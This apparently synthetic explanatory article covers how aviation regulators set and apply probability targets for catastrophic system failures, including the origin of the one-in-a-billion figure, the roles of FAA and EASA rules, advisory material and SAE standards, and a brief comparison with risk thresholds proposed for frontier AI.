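# Catastrophic-Failure Targets in Aviation Regulation, Assessment Methods in SAE Standards, and Whether Frontier AI Could Divide the Work the Same Way

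## How airliner systems are approved, and the question for AI

Aviation authorities approve aircraft designs through type certification. The authority is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and, since 2003, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in the European Union. A type certificate covers a design rather than an individual aircraft, and no newly developed type may enter service without one. Each authority validates certificates issued by foreign authorities, so a manufacturer that wants to sell an airliner in both the United States and the European Union has to satisfy both agencies.

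The company applying for approval, usually the manufacturer, does most of the work. EASA's *Aircraft certification* describes four steps. The applicant first presents its project, and the requirements in force on the date of application become the starting point, known as the certification basis. EASA can add conditions for innovative features, according to *From idea to the sky*. Next, the applicant proposes how it will demonstrate compliance with each requirement, and EASA has to accept the plan. The third step, the demonstration, takes longest and includes analysis, simulation, ground tests and flight tests. For a large aircraft, the applicant has five years to finish on the agreed basis, with extensions possible. EASA's experts read documents and witness tests, and how closely they examine the evidence depends on the risk. If they are satisfied, EASA issues the certificate.

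American law also puts the burden of showing compliance on the applicant. Under *§ 21.17 Designation of applicable regulations*, in the eCFR (the government's online edition of its regulations), an applicant "must show" that its aircraft meets the applicable requirements. Section 21.20, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), also requires the applicant to give the FAA the means by which it has shown compliance and a statement certifying that it has complied. Under section 21.21, which the repair-station association ARSA (2024) reprints for training, the applicant has a right to the certificate if its design, test reports and computations show compliance and the FAA makes the necessary findings. An authority can therefore withhold a certificate because the applicant has not shown compliance, without having to prove the design dangerous.

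### Rule, advisory material and industry practice

Three kinds of document govern how an applicant shows that the airplane's systems are safe enough. They differ in who writes them and how binding they are.

The first is the rule, which for airliners in the United States is 14 CFR 25.1309 (section 1309 in part 25 of title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations). It applies to almost any equipment or system on the airplane, and the FAA revised it in *System Safety Assessments* (2024), in force since 26 September 2024. Under paragraph (b), each catastrophic failure condition must be "extremely improbable" and must not result from a single failure. Each hazardous one must be "extremely remote" and each major one "remote". The rule does not define these three terms numerically. Its European counterpart is CS 25.1309 (CS stands for certification specification). The two texts are similar, and in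 2024 the FAA brought its rules closer to EASA's. Almost every organisation that commented on the draft had asked for this, because they did not want to prove the same design twice under two wordings.

The numbers appear in advisory material, where a regulator describes one way of complying that it will accept. The FAA's is Advisory Circular (AC) 25.1309-1B, *System Design and Analysis* (2024). EASA's is AMC 25.1309 (acceptable means of compliance), which it publishes together with the rule in *CS 25.1301 Function and installation*. An applicant may propose a different method. A design that meets the numerical guidelines in the FAA's circular supplies what the agency calls "some, but not necessarily sufficient, evidence" of compliance.

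Industry practice supplies the procedure. SAE International, an engineering standards body, publishes Aerospace Recommended Practices (ARPs) and released new editions of two of them on 20 December 2023. *ARP4754B Guidelines for Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2023) covers the development of the airplane and its systems, including how a company checks that it has written the right requirements (validation) and that the finished design meets them (verification). *ARP4761A Guidelines for Conducting the Safety Assessment Process* (2023) explains how to find out what can go wrong and how likely it is. It does not cover security threats, and SAE International acknowledges that "other processes may be equally effective". The FAA accepts the methods in ARP4754 and ARP4761 as valid when an applicant applies them correctly, but does not require them. Software and electronic hardware have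 separate standards.

A single requirement shows how the documents fit together. Suppose an airliner's pilots can move its control surfaces only by hydraulic power, so that losing all of it would probably destroy the airplane. Under section 25.1309, the manufacturer must make that loss extremely improbable. The advisory circular gives about one in a billion per flight hour as a calculated probability that would fit that term. The manufacturer can calculate the probability with a technique from ARP4761A, such as a fault tree, which is a diagram that traces the loss back to the combinations of smaller failures that could cause it.

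### Failure conditions and the probabilities allowed for them

All three kinds of document depend on the idea of a failure condition. The FAA uses "failure" for an occurrence after which a component no longer works as intended. A failure condition is a state that affects the airplane, its occupants or other people, and that one or more failures or errors cause or contribute to, taking into account the phase of flight, the weather and other outside events. For example, a seized pump is a failure, while the loss of all hydraulic power during an approach is a failure condition to which pumps, leaks, a design mistake or a maintenance error could contribute. The probability limits apply to failure conditions, so the manufacturer has to work back from outcomes to causes and cannot simply certify its parts one by one.

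The FAA and EASA both sort failure conditions into five classes by the severity of their effects, which the applicant works out by reviewing the airplane's functions:

- **No safety effect.** Passengers or cabin crew may suffer inconvenience, as when the entertainment system stops working.
- **Minor.** Safety margins shrink slightly, or the pilots have a little more to do, such as a routine change of flight plan.
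- **Major.** Margins shrink significantly, the crew's workload rises significantly, or people on board suffer physical distress and possibly injuries.
- **Hazardous.** Margins shrink greatly, or the pilots are so overloaded that nobody can rely on them to do their tasks accurately or completely, or a relatively small number of people other than the pilots suffer serious or fatal injuries.
- **Catastrophic.** Two or more people die, usually with the loss of the airplane.

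The worse the effect, the rarer the failure condition has to be. For each of the three most severe classes, the table gives the term used in the rule, the definition the FAA added in a new section 25.4 in 2024, and the figure in the FAA's circular. EASA uses the same three limits.

| Severity | Required probability | Meaning in §25.4 | Average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | Remote | Not expected to happen to each airplane of the type in its lifetime, but may happen several times in the total life of a number of them | On the order of 10⁻⁵ or less (1 in 100,000) |
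| Hazardous | Extremely remote | Not expected to happen to each airplane of the type in its lifetime, but may happen a few times in the total life of all of them | On the order of 10⁻⁷ or less (1 in 10 million) |
| Catastrophic | Extremely improbable | Not expected to happen at all in the total life of all airplanes of the type | On the order of 10⁻⁹ or less (1 in a billion) |

Minor conditions may be "probable", meaning that one or more are expected in each airplane's lifetime. The applicant does not need to calculate anything for them. Conditions with no safety effect have no probability limit.

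The verbal definitions are stated in terms of airplanes, so relating them to the hourly figures requires an average probability per flight hour. This is the number of times the condition is predicted to occur over the working life of every airplane of the type, divided by the total hours those airplanes will fly. One airplane flying continuously would need about 114,000 years to log a billion hours, but a large fleet accumulates hours much faster, and the definition of "extremely improbable" covers the whole fleet. The limit applies to each failure condition separately, not to the airplane's overall accident rate, although regulators derived it by dividing up an overall accident rate. For the two rarest categories, the FAA treats a result within a factor of three as still "on the order of" the limit, so a calculated 3 × 10⁻⁹ could be accepted for a catastrophic condition.

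The most important requirement uses the term "extremely improbable," which Section 25.4 reserves for a condition that is "not anticipated to occur" even once while any airplane of the type remains in service. The FAA's wider aim is that such a condition should never occur on any airliner covered by the standard. But the agency rules on one application at a time, so in practice an applicant argues only about the airplanes it will build under its own certificate. Even then, the FAA generally considers a calculation insufficient without engineering judgment, because both the inputs and the analysis are uncertain.

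Bombardier and Garmin asked the FAA to keep these definitions in guidance, where it could amend them more easily, rather than in the rule. The FAA refused, saying that it needed section 25.4 to define key terms in the revised rules. It also warned that "extremely remote" in sections 25.933 and 25.937 originally meant what "extremely improbable" means today.

### The fail-safe idea

The probability limits add to an older principle, fail-safe design, which assumes that things will break. The FAA asks applicants to assume that any single element, component or connection may fail during any flight, however unlikely that is, and to make sure that the result is not catastrophic. Applicants should then consider further failures on the same flight, including latent ones, which nobody detects when they happen. In its circular, the FAA lists eleven techniques for fail-safe design, including backup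 systems, physical separation, crew warnings and margins of strength, and adds that one technique alone is seldom enough.

The hydraulic systems on the McDonnell Douglas DC-10, a 1970s airliner, illustrate both the idea and how it can go wrong. According to the accident report that the FAA (2022) reproduces, the airplane had three independent hydraulic systems, each powered by a different engine. The crew could keep flying and land with any one of them, but if all three failed, the design gave them no way to move the controls by hand. Suppose, for illustration, that each system failed on one in a thousand one-hour flights. If the failures were independent, all three would fail on the same flight once in a billion flights (1/1,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/1,000).

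That calculation depends on the parts failing independently. On 19 July 1989, the fan disk of the tail engine on United Airlines flight 232 broke apart, and the fragments led to the loss of all three hydraulic systems. The airplane crashed as the crew tried to land at Sioux Gateway Airport in Iowa. Of the 296 people on board, 111 died, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *United Airlines Flight 232 McDonnell Douglas DC-10-10*. NASA (2008), in lessons for its own engineers, described the design as having a common-cause failure mode, in which one event could defeat several supposedly independent parts.

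The manufacturer had considered the danger from engine debris. It had run the hydraulic lines along separate routes and kept those of the third system forward of part of the tail to limit their exposure. It had also demonstrated to the FAA that the system complied with a rule that no single engine failure may jeopardise safe operation. The investigators concluded, in a report the FAA reproduces, that random engine debris should have received more consideration in both the design and the certification requirements. An applicant can thus satisfy the authority that its airplane meets a requirement when it does not. The accident also helps explain why the present rule bans catastrophic single failures as well as setting a probability limit. An analyst may calculate a probability of one in a billion only because they have missed a single event that would cause several failures at once.

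The FAA exempts uncontained engine rotor bursts, the kind of failure that brought down flight 232, from section 25.1309(b) and so from the one-in-a-billion requirement. Section 25.903(d)(1) applies instead, and it requires design precautions that minimise the hazard but sets no probability.

### The question for AI

People who work on the risks of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models, cite aviation because, unlike their own field, it has a stated limit on the probability of a catastrophe and accepted ways of arguing that a design meets it. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, give the FAA's one in a billion as an example of a risk threshold, a limit stated as a likelihood and a severity of harm. AI companies have mostly adopted capability thresholds instead, which are levels of ability that trigger specified safeguards,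 such as the ability to give useful instructions for acquiring a biological weapon. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) also contrasts capability thresholds with the aviation figure, and objects that ability is only a proxy for risk, since the danger also depends on circumstances outside the model, such as who might want to misuse it. Koessler and colleagues agree that risk thresholds are more principled, but advise companies to rely mainly on capability thresholds for now because estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable to be the main basis for decisions. They consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to say how much risk is acceptable. Their position separates two questions that aviation has answered in separate documents and that remain open for frontier AI: who could set a target for catastrophic harm, and what method, if any, could show that a particular AI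 system meets it.

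## Where the one-in-a-billion figure came from and what it permits

The limit of one in a billion per flight hour dates from the certification of the Anglo-French airliner Concorde. British officials took the accident record of the time, estimated how much of it was due to aircraft systems, and divided that share among the catastrophic failure conditions they assumed an airplane had. The FAA describes the calculation in an appendix to its 2024 circular, and EASA gives a shorter version in its acceptable means of compliance.

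Regulators had long managed without such numbers. Early airworthiness codes prescribed particular features, and the aviation magazine Vertical quotes one that required guards on chain sprockets to keep the chain from jamming. Such rules suited airplanes whose systems were simple and mostly independent of one another. But the automatic landing systems of the early 1960s had so many connections and dependencies that their safety was no longer obvious. Authorities therefore began to state the level of safety they expected and left the designer to show that a system reached it. Concorde's highly complex systems made this change more urgent.

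### From the accident record to 10⁻⁹

According to the FAA, the British authority put the rate of severe accidents in the 1960s at about one per million flight hours, or 10⁻⁶ per hour. It roughly estimated that 10 percent of those accidents came from hazards in the design of the airplane's systems. It therefore decided that all of Concorde's systems together should contribute at most a tenth of the overall rate, which is 10⁻⁷ per hour, or one accident per ten million hours.

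For catastrophes, the Concorde standard limited only the combined probability of all catastrophic conditions, which had to stay within 10⁻⁷. It gave probabilities for the less severe categories but none for an individual catastrophic condition, because the fail-safe principle already ruled out catastrophe from a single failure.

The total proved awkward to enforce. As EASA explains, nobody can say whether an airplane meets it until someone has analysed all the systems numerically and put the results together. A manufacturer with a finished analysis of its hydraulics would still not know whether the hydraulics were good enough, since the answer would depend on how much of the allowance the electrical system and the flight controls had used up. The British authority therefore made a simplifying assumption when it carried the Concorde provisions over into its general code, the British Civil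 Airworthiness Requirements (BCAR). It supposed that an airplane had no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions arising from its systems, and it gave each an equal share of the total:

10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

This share did not apply to single failures, which the fail-safe principle still ruled out.

The division is arithmetically sound because the probability that at least one of a hundred conditions occurs can never exceed the sum of their separate probabilities. A hundred conditions at 10⁻⁹ each therefore have a combined probability of at most 10⁻⁷. Pike (2010) calculates the exact probability for independent conditions and finds that the sum overstates it by only about 5 × 10⁻¹⁵.

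Some of the inputs are better supported than others. The accident rate was a heavily rounded observation, which EASA attributes to historical evidence about serious accidents with operational and airframe-related causes. The 10 percent was an estimate. According to EASA's guidance, regulators "arbitrarily" assumed the number of conditions to be a hundred. If they had assumed fifty, the limit today would be 2 × 10⁻⁹, and if a thousand, 10⁻¹⁰. The calculation also depends on a judgment about what people should tolerate, which accident statistics could not supply: that systems in a new design should cause serious accidents no more often than systems had in the past.

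### Other accounts of the same number

Vertical starts from a different accident rate, roughly four per million hours worldwide from all causes in the 1970s. It attributes 10 percent of those accidents to aircraft systems, which makes four per ten million hours. In its account, regulators wanted to improve on that rate, so they set the objective at one per ten million hours and then divided by a hundred as before. The starting rates may differ because Vertical counts every accident and EASA counts only serious ones with certain causes. On EASA's account, the limit holds new airplanes to the historical rate, while on Vertical's it requires a quarter of that rate. If regulators had applied EASA's principle to Vertical's accident rate, they would have arrived at 4 × 10⁻⁹ per condition. The figure of 10⁻⁷ looks more like a round number that several lines of reasoning could support than a measured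 result.

Another line of reasoning starts from the life of a fleet. Ladkin (2024), in *Difference between software reliability and astrology*, a message to a mailing list on system safety, quotes it from *Systematic Safety*, a book by E. Lloyd and W. Tye that Britain's Civil Aviation Authority published in 1982. Lloyd and Tye write that the intention was that catastrophic system failures "should virtually never occur in the whole fleet life". They take a hundred catastrophic effects at 10⁻⁹ each, a total of 10⁻⁷, and imagine a fleet of 100 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year. The fleet would take about 33 years to fly ten million hours, so one of the hundred catastrophes might occur once in that time. Lloyd and Tye considered that close to "virtually never".

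Lloyd and Tye used the fleet to check a limit they already had. The computer scientist John Rushby, whom Pike quotes, uses almost the same fleet to explain where the limit comes from. He supposes ten potentially catastrophic failures in each of ten subsystems and a fleet that flies about 10⁷ hours in its lifetime. For none of the hundred failures to occur in that time, each can have a probability of no more than about 10⁻⁹ per hour. At that probability, however, the expected number of catastrophes over the fleet's lifetime is one, and the chance of at least one is 63 percent.

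The accident-record and fleet-life arguments give the same answer only because two numbers happen to match. The tolerated rate was one accident per ten million hours, and a fleet of the size Lloyd and Tye imagined flies about ten million hours. For a larger fleet, the accident-record argument still gives 10⁻⁹, but the fleet-life argument gives a smaller probability because the fleet will fly more hours.

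### From British code to American and European guidance

The wording of the requirement is older than the one-in-a-billion figure. The FAA traces "extremely remote", the predecessor of "extremely improbable", to an American airworthiness rule of November 1945. In 1970 the agency revised its rules to make applicants consider multiple failures as well as single ones, and added probability terms to section 25.1309. It first published figures for those terms in 1982.

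Those figures appeared in the FAA's first circular on the subject, *System Design Analysis* (AC 25.1309-1, 1982). The agency adopted the British limit of 10⁻⁹ for "extremely improbable" events, which it defined as so unlikely that engineers need not expect them ever to occur, unless they judged otherwise on engineering grounds. The circular gave only three numerical ranges, which it described as goals and treated as overlapping because probability estimates are inexact. "Improbable" covered everything between roughly 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹, and an applicant had to agree with the FAA on a suitable value within that range.

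In the next edition, AC 25.1309-1A of 1988, the FAA defined "extremely improbable" in terms of the life of the whole fleet, as section 25.4 does now, but kept the same number. It explained the number's origin only by referring in general terms to historical data on accidents and hazardous incidents that failures had contributed to.

European regulators published more of the reasoning than the FAA did. The Joint Aviation Authorities, through which they coordinated their rules before EASA existed, issued AMJ 25.1309 (Advisory Material Joint) as a close counterpart to the 1988 FAA circular. Its background section gave the whole calculation, from one accident per million hours to the arbitrary assumption of a hundred potential catastrophic failure conditions. The AMJ also kept the British "hazardous" category, which the FAA had merged into a broader one. EASA took over this guidance in October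 2003, with its first certification specifications for large airplanes, and still prints the derivation in nearly the same words.

In AC 25.1309-1B (2024), the FAA finally adopted the hazardous category but kept the 10⁻⁹ figure. Its stated reason is that the safety airplanes have achieved in service, through fail-safe design and a combination of numerical and non-numerical guidance, continues to be acceptable. The agency does not claim that anyone has recounted the failure conditions or updated the accident rate from the 1960s.

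### What a result at the limit is worth

The phrase "on the order of" has accompanied the figure since 1982, but in the 2024 circular the FAA quantified it. The circular allows a factor of three for hazardous and catastrophic conditions and a factor of two for major ones. The FAA may accept a larger factor case by case, because at very low probabilities many features of the analysis can affect the result. EASA uses the same phrase in its definitions of the probability terms but attaches no factor to it.

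The tolerance exists because engineers seldom know component failure rates precisely enough to calculate the probability of a whole failure condition accurately. A computed 1.2 × 10⁻⁹ is therefore not good evidence that a design is worse than one with a computed 0.9 × 10⁻⁹. The same uncertainty could equally justify a stricter limit. The FAA asks applicants to account for it conservatively, so the factor of three is easiest to defend when the inputs are already pessimistic.

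A result below the limit is not conclusive either. The FAA warns applicants against using the numbers apart from the rest of the guidance. If relevant experience indicates that a failure condition can occur, a calculated probability under 10⁻⁹ is not enough. Suppose a manufacturer computes 10⁻¹⁰ for the loss of all cockpit displays, but an airliner with similar equipment has already lost all its displays in flight. That incident is evidence against the calculation, and the manufacturer has to explain why its design is different.

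The FAA also says that the values in its circular do not represent "accident-rate goals or expectations". Officials derived the one-in-a-billion figure from an accident rate, and the agency once described it as a goal, but the limit applies to one failure condition at a time. The agency offers the numbers only for judging "statistically controllable" hazards, which in practice means those whose causes have failure rates that engineers can estimate. By the original British estimate, nine in ten severe accidents had causes other than the design of the systems, so an airplane could meet every limit and still have an accident rate that depended mostly on those other causes.

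### What the limit adds up to over a fleet

If a manufacturer builds 5,000 airliners of one type and each flies 60,000 hours before it retires, which takes 20 years at Lloyd and Tye's pace of 3,000 hours a year, the fleet flies 3 × 10⁸ hours in all. A failure condition with a probability of exactly 10⁻⁹ per hour would then be expected to occur 0.3 times over the fleet's life. If occurrences are independent and the rate is constant, the chance of at least one is 1 − e⁻⁰·³, or about 26 percent. The table compares this fleet with the one Lloyd and Tye had in mind, and adds the case in which the full factor of three applies to every condition.

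| Fleet | Total flight hours | Probability of each condition per hour | Expected occurrences of one condition | Chance of at least one | Expected occurrences of a hundred conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 aircraft (Lloyd and Tye) | 10⁷ | 10⁻⁹ | 0.01 | 1% | 1 |
| 5,000 aircraft | 3 × 10⁸ | 10⁻⁹ | 0.3 | 26% | 30 |
| 5,000 aircraft | 3 × 10⁸ | 3 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.9 | 59% | 90 |

In the second row, thirty catastrophes over 20 years average three every two years, in a single type of airplane and from its systems alone. That is the most the 10⁻⁹ limit would allow with a hundred conditions, not a forecast. It assumes every condition is exactly at its limit, but an applicant can do much better, and the ban on catastrophic single failures often forces it to. The sum may also count the same event more than once, since a total loss of electrical power could appear among the failure conditions of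 several systems. Still, a manufacturer can meet the limit for every condition and have a total over the fleet's life that is far from "virtually never".

The cause is mostly the size of the fleet. The example Ladkin quotes uses a fleet of 100 aircraft. In 2024 he counted 1,115 Boeing 787s in service and 11,000 to 12,000 Boeing 737s delivered, though not all of those 737s still fly. In the same exchange, Koopman (2024) reads the 1988 guidance as covering all aircraft of one type rather than the whole world fleet, and points out that there was much less air traffic when the FAA wrote it. Each of the hundred conditions would need a limit of about 3 × 10⁻¹¹, thirty times stricter than the present figure, to bring the expected number of catastrophes in the 5,000-aircraft fleet back down to one.

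As fleets grow, a condition can therefore meet the number without meeting the verbal definition. In Lloyd and Tye's fleet, a condition at 10⁻⁹ has a 1 percent chance of ever occurring, so an engineer can comfortably say that nobody anticipates it. That is harder to say at 26 percent, and hard to say at all at the 59 percent that the factor of three allows. Because the verbal definition is in the rule and the number is only in the guidance, a manufacturer that expects to sell thousands of airplanes has good reason to aim well below 10⁻⁹.

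Whether regulators should lower the number itself depends on whether they mean to limit the risk to each passenger or the total number of accidents. A passenger's chance of dying on a given flight does not change when the manufacturer sells more airplanes, which favours a fixed hourly limit. A fixed limit also means the authority does not have to approve a design for a small fleet but reject it for a large one, when nobody knows at certification how many airplanes will sell. In 1962, during the debate over supersonic airliners, Lundberg argued instead that the risk to the individual passenger was already too low to be of much concern, and that what mattered was the number of accidents per year. On his view, regulators should tighten the hourly limit as traffic grows, but they have kept it at 10⁻⁹.

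Another problem is that the limit assumes a hundred catastrophic conditions but applies to each one separately. An airplane with 300 such conditions may therefore have a total probability of 3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, three times what the British authority meant to allow. In the illustrative fleet, the expected number of catastrophes would rise from 30 to 90. This excess would have violated the original standard for Concorde, which limited the total, but it does not violate the 10⁻⁹ limit, whose purpose was to make calculating the total unnecessary.

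The number of catastrophic conditions also depends on how the analyst counts them. Vertical observes that at the level of the whole aircraft only a few conditions are catastrophic, such as an unrecoverable loss of control, or misleading information on all the cockpit displays while the pilots are flying on instruments. Rushby reached a hundred by counting within subsystems. An analyst who treats loss of control as one condition can allow it a probability of 10⁻⁹, while one who splits it into ten, according to which system fails, can allow ten times as much in total. The arithmetic doesn't prevent overly generous splitting, but human review can, at least in principle. In 1988 the FAA was already asking applicants to obtain its early agreement on the list of failure conditions, their severity, and how they would show compliance.

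## Who writes the rule, the number and the methods

The one-in-a-billion limit has never appeared in section 25.1309, the American rule it interprets. The FAA states the requirement there in words, gives the figure in a circular, and accepts methods that committees of engineers write for SAE International. In Europe, the figure is even further removed from the binding text. Regulation 2018/1139 of the European Parliament and the Council requires aircraft to meet the essential requirements in an annex. That annex, in EASA's *Essential requirements for airworthiness* (2018), requires only an "inverse relationship" between the probability of a failure condition and the severity of its effects. The legislators left EASA to decide how steep that relationship should be.

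The annex also has looser wording on single failures. A catastrophic failure condition must not result "from a single failure not shown to be extremely improbable". On a literal reading, a manufacturer could keep a part whose failure would destroy the airplane if it showed that the part would practically never fail. Neither Section 25.1309 nor EASA's own specification for airliners has this exception. The annex covers more than airliners, and the legislators accept that some parts of helicopters and small airplanes cannot meet the single-failure criterion.

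EASA itself writes the two layers below the annex, the certification specifications and the acceptable means of compliance. The specifications, including CS 25.1309, become binding on a manufacturer only when EASA makes them part of the certification basis for a particular airplane. The acceptable means of compliance, which contain the 10⁻⁹ figure, remain optional even then. An American rule binds everyone who applies for certification after it takes effect, and the FAA can normally change it only by publishing a proposal and answering the comments.

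### What "non-binding" means for an applicant

The FAA writes in its 2024 circular that the contents lack the force of law and that nobody has to use them. The word "must" applies only to applicants that have chosen the method the circular describes. The FAA isn't bound by the circular either, and can demand further evidence if it learns of circumstances in which an airplane could follow the circular and still fall short of the rule. Following the circular therefore gives a manufacturer a strong case, but doesn't guarantee that the FAA will accept it.

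Suppose a manufacturer counts only twenty catastrophic failure conditions on a simple new airplane. It might argue that each could have a probability of 5 × 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, since the twenty would still add up to the 10⁻⁷ that British officials originally allowed for all such conditions combined. Section 25.1309 doesn't rule this argument out, but the manufacturer would have to persuade the FAA that a condition at five times the usual limit still meets the legal test of being "not anticipated to occur" in the life of the fleet. To sell in Europe, it would also have to persuade EASA. A competitor that used 10⁻⁹ would have to defend its analysis but not its choice of limit.

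Because manufacturers need two approvals, the shared guidance has more influence than its legal status suggests. According to the FAA, where the American and European requirements differ, a manufacturer must meet both or obtain special permission, such as an exemption or a finding that its design is equally safe. Few companies would want to add to that work by inventing their own criteria.

A voluntary method can also become a commitment once an applicant chooses it. One example is development assurance, the planned checking by which a company tries to catch mistakes in its requirements and design. The FAA's *Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (AC 20-174, 2011) is not mandatory, and it recognises ARP4754A as one acceptable way to do this checking. But an applicant that uses the circular should write a plan stating the assurance levels it has assigned, why it assigned them, and the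 processes it will follow. The plan "requires FAA concurrence". The applicant can still propose another method later, but that would mean reopening an agreement on which its engineers may have based years of work.

The ARPs are a step further from the law than the circulars. The FAA accepts their methods only "when correctly applied", so an FAA engineer can accept fault trees as a technique and still reject a particular one. SAE International's *Guidelines for Conducting the Safety Assessment Process on Civil Aircraft* (2023), the current edition of ARP4761, is also meant to help companies meet their own internal safety standards.

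### The committees that write the methods

SAE International's S-18 committee writes ARP4754 and ARP4761. Aerospace America traces the committee to an FAA recommendation in 1992. Aircraft technology was quickly becoming more complicated, and manufacturers were assessing it with different techniques and processes, which made it hard to compare airplanes and make sure that each met the same safety objectives. Eric Peterson, an FAA safety engineer, recalled that the agency wanted to bring the industry together to agree on the best approach. The committee published the first editions of both documents in 1996. The magazine gives their lengths as about 115 pages for ARP4754 and 331 for ARP4761, and Peterson said their size is why they take so long to write and agree on.

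The regulator suggested the committee and also helped lead it, with Peterson as vice chair while it revised ARP4754. Mike Noorman, a consultant, took over as chair in April 2023, and by that autumn Andy Wallington, a system safety engineer at Boeing, was a vice chair. SAE International's *Evolving SAE Aircraft Safety Standards* (2023) describes a stronger role for the FAA than the magazine does, saying the committee was "tasked by the FAA" to turn the industry's agreed safety procedures into a recommended practice. In *The twin pillars of aircraft safety* (2023), Wallington said that SAE committees develop guidance for both regulators and practitioners.

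The committee works by consensus, which limits what it will publish. Noorman told Aerospace America that the 2023 editions deliberately leave out cybersecurity, and that the committee watches emerging subjects that may not yet have industry consensus. A committee like this is well placed to record good practice that most manufacturers already accept, but less likely to impose a technique they think is too expensive.

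S-18's European partner is Working Group 63 (WG-63) of EUROCAE, which develops aviation standards. The two groups write the documents jointly and publish them under separate numbers, so ARP4754B is also ED-79B and ARP4761A is also ED-135. EUROCAE's *WG-63* lists chairs from Airbus and the engine maker Safran, a secretary from GE Aviation Systems, and a document editor from Liebherr, which makes aircraft equipment. None of these officers works for EASA, but EASA hosted the group's hundredth plenary meeting in March 2026, according to EUROCAE's *WG-63 Marks Its 100th Plenary Meeting Milestone in Cologne* (2026). The group is currently comparing the American and European versions of section 1309 and working on a paper about using large language models in aircraft development, which it hopes to publish in 2028.

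Regulators can take years to recognise a committee's new edition. In AC 20-174, the FAA recognises the 2010 edition of ARP4754. The FAA still listed that circular as active in 2026, and the listing did not mention the 2023 edition, ARP4754B. Jama Software's *ARP4754B Explained* reports that no revision of the circular cites the new edition. It adds that the FAA's 2026 lists of certification issues for transport airplanes describe AC 20-174 as covering the required aspects of ARP4754B, but only in one item on avionics. EASA issued a certification memorandum based on the new edition in December 2024.

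The FAA avoided this delay in its 2024 circular on section 25.1309 by listing the ARPs without edition letters and asking readers to use the latest version. When S-18 publishes a new edition, the methods the FAA refers to change without any action by the agency. The FAA can still object in a particular case, because the methods are acceptable only if applicants apply them correctly.

### How manufacturers helped draft the criteria

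FAA staff help write the industry's methods, and manufacturers have helped draft the FAA's criteria through the Aviation Rulemaking Advisory Committee (ARAC). The agency established ARAC in January 1991 to advise it on safety rules, and by 2002 the committee had 64 member organisations from across aviation. The FAA hoped their first-hand knowledge would help it write better rules faster and with fewer of its own staff.

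According to the FAA's *Task 2* (1996), a file on the revision of section 25.1309, the agency asked ARAC in May 1996 to review the rule, the corresponding European requirement and the guidance on both. If changes were needed, ARAC was also to draft the documents and an economic analysis. ARAC gave the task to a working group of experts. Anyone with relevant expertise could ask to join, but the group met in private and did not announce its meetings.

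In August 2002 ARAC sent back a draft notice of proposed rulemaking, written in the FAA's voice ("the FAA proposes"). The draft contained the main structure of the present rule, including its three probability terms and its ban on catastrophic single failures. In it, ARAC acknowledged that the numerical guidelines had caused "misinterpretation, confusion, and controversy" since 1982, but did not propose to drop the numbers or to put them in the rule.

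EASA included the group's recommendations in its first specifications for large airplanes, in October 2003. The FAA did not issue its own final rule until August 2024. Until then, according to the FAA, the practice was to use the working group's June 2002 draft circular, nicknamed the "Arsenal" draft. The draft, which the FAA had not formally adopted, split the old "major" category in two and gave hazardous conditions their own limit of 10⁻⁷.

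A second ARAC group worked on latent failures because the committee's earlier groups had given the FAA inconsistent advice about them. The FAA assigned the task in 2006, after discussions with the European, Canadian and Brazilian authorities, and the group reported in 2010. The 2024 rule includes many of its recommendations.

ARAC could only make recommendations, and the FAA decided which to accept, published them as proposals and answered comments before adopting anything. The one-in-a-billion figure predates the committee, so manufacturers did not use ARAC to choose their own limit for catastrophes. Manufacturers had more influence over the categories, the wording and the treatment of latent failures than over that figure. The public could comment when the FAA published its proposal in December 2022, but much of the text reflected choices that a private working group had made twenty years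 earlier.

### The dispute over 1/1000

The 10⁻⁹ limit stayed in guidance throughout the 2024 rulemaking, but companies and authorities disagreed about where to put another limit, of 1/1000 on the probability that a latent failure is present. The FAA had proposed to write it into paragraph (b)(4) of section 25.1309, which covers every latent failure that could contribute to a hazardous or catastrophic condition. Manufacturers would have had to eliminate such failures where practical. Otherwise, they would have had to keep the probability within 1/1000 between inspections or, if that was also impractical, minimise the time a failure could remain hidden.

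Garmin, which makes avionics, objected that the limit did not depend on how many other failures had to occur. A latent failure that was dangerous only in combination with four others would have faced the same limit as one that needed a single further failure. Garmin argued that companies might have to redesign conventional systems that regulators had long accepted, or pay for analysis and negotiation to avoid redesigning them. It suggested moving the number to the circular, where meeting it would be one way for a manufacturer to show that it had minimised the risk. Bombardier and the Canadian and Brazilian authorities also wanted the number removed from paragraph (b)(4), to match EASA's text.

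The FAA agreed. It noted that the 2010 ARAC report had recommended the 1/1000 limit only for a narrower group of cases, in which two failures together cause a catastrophe and either can stay hidden for more than one flight. Also at Garmin's request, the agency exempted a latent failure from paragraph (b)(4) if the system would meet its probability limits even with that failure already present. EASA's rule has no such exemption.

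The FAA kept the number in the rule for the narrower group, designs in which a latent (hidden) failure leaves the airplane one further failure away from catastrophe. Under paragraph (b)(5), the probabilities of the latent failures that could combine with each active failure must add up to no more than 1/1000. EASA already had the same limit in its text.

Whether the number is in the rule or in guidance matters to a designer who calculates a probability of 1/500. Under paragraph (b)(4), the designer can argue that the company has minimised the risk in some other way. Under paragraph (b)(5), the design does not comply, and the company has to change it or seek special permission. A number in a rule leaves less room for argument than one in guidance, gives every applicant the same limit, and makes exceptions more visible.

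The verbal definitions of the probability terms moved in the opposite direction, from guidance into section 25.4, over the objections of Bombardier and Garmin. The Brazilian authority wanted them in the general definitions in part 1 of the regulations. Everett Morris had asked for much the same thing in a 1986 petition, summarised in the FAA file. He proposed defining an extremely improbable failure as one not expected on any aircraft of the type during the life of the fleet. The FAA adopted nearly that definition 38 years later, but put it in part 25.

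Other sections of the 2024 rule contain numbers too. If a control surface jams, section 25.671 allows a combined probability of at most 1/1000 for any further failures that could prevent a safe landing. Section 25.302 ties the required strength of the structure to the probability that a system has failed. For some failures with a rate above 10⁻³ per flight hour, it requires the structure to withstand 1.5 times the calculated loads. The FAA is thus willing to put probabilities in rules, and it stated the main safety targets in words by choice, not because the law required it.

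### Engines, small airplanes and air taxis

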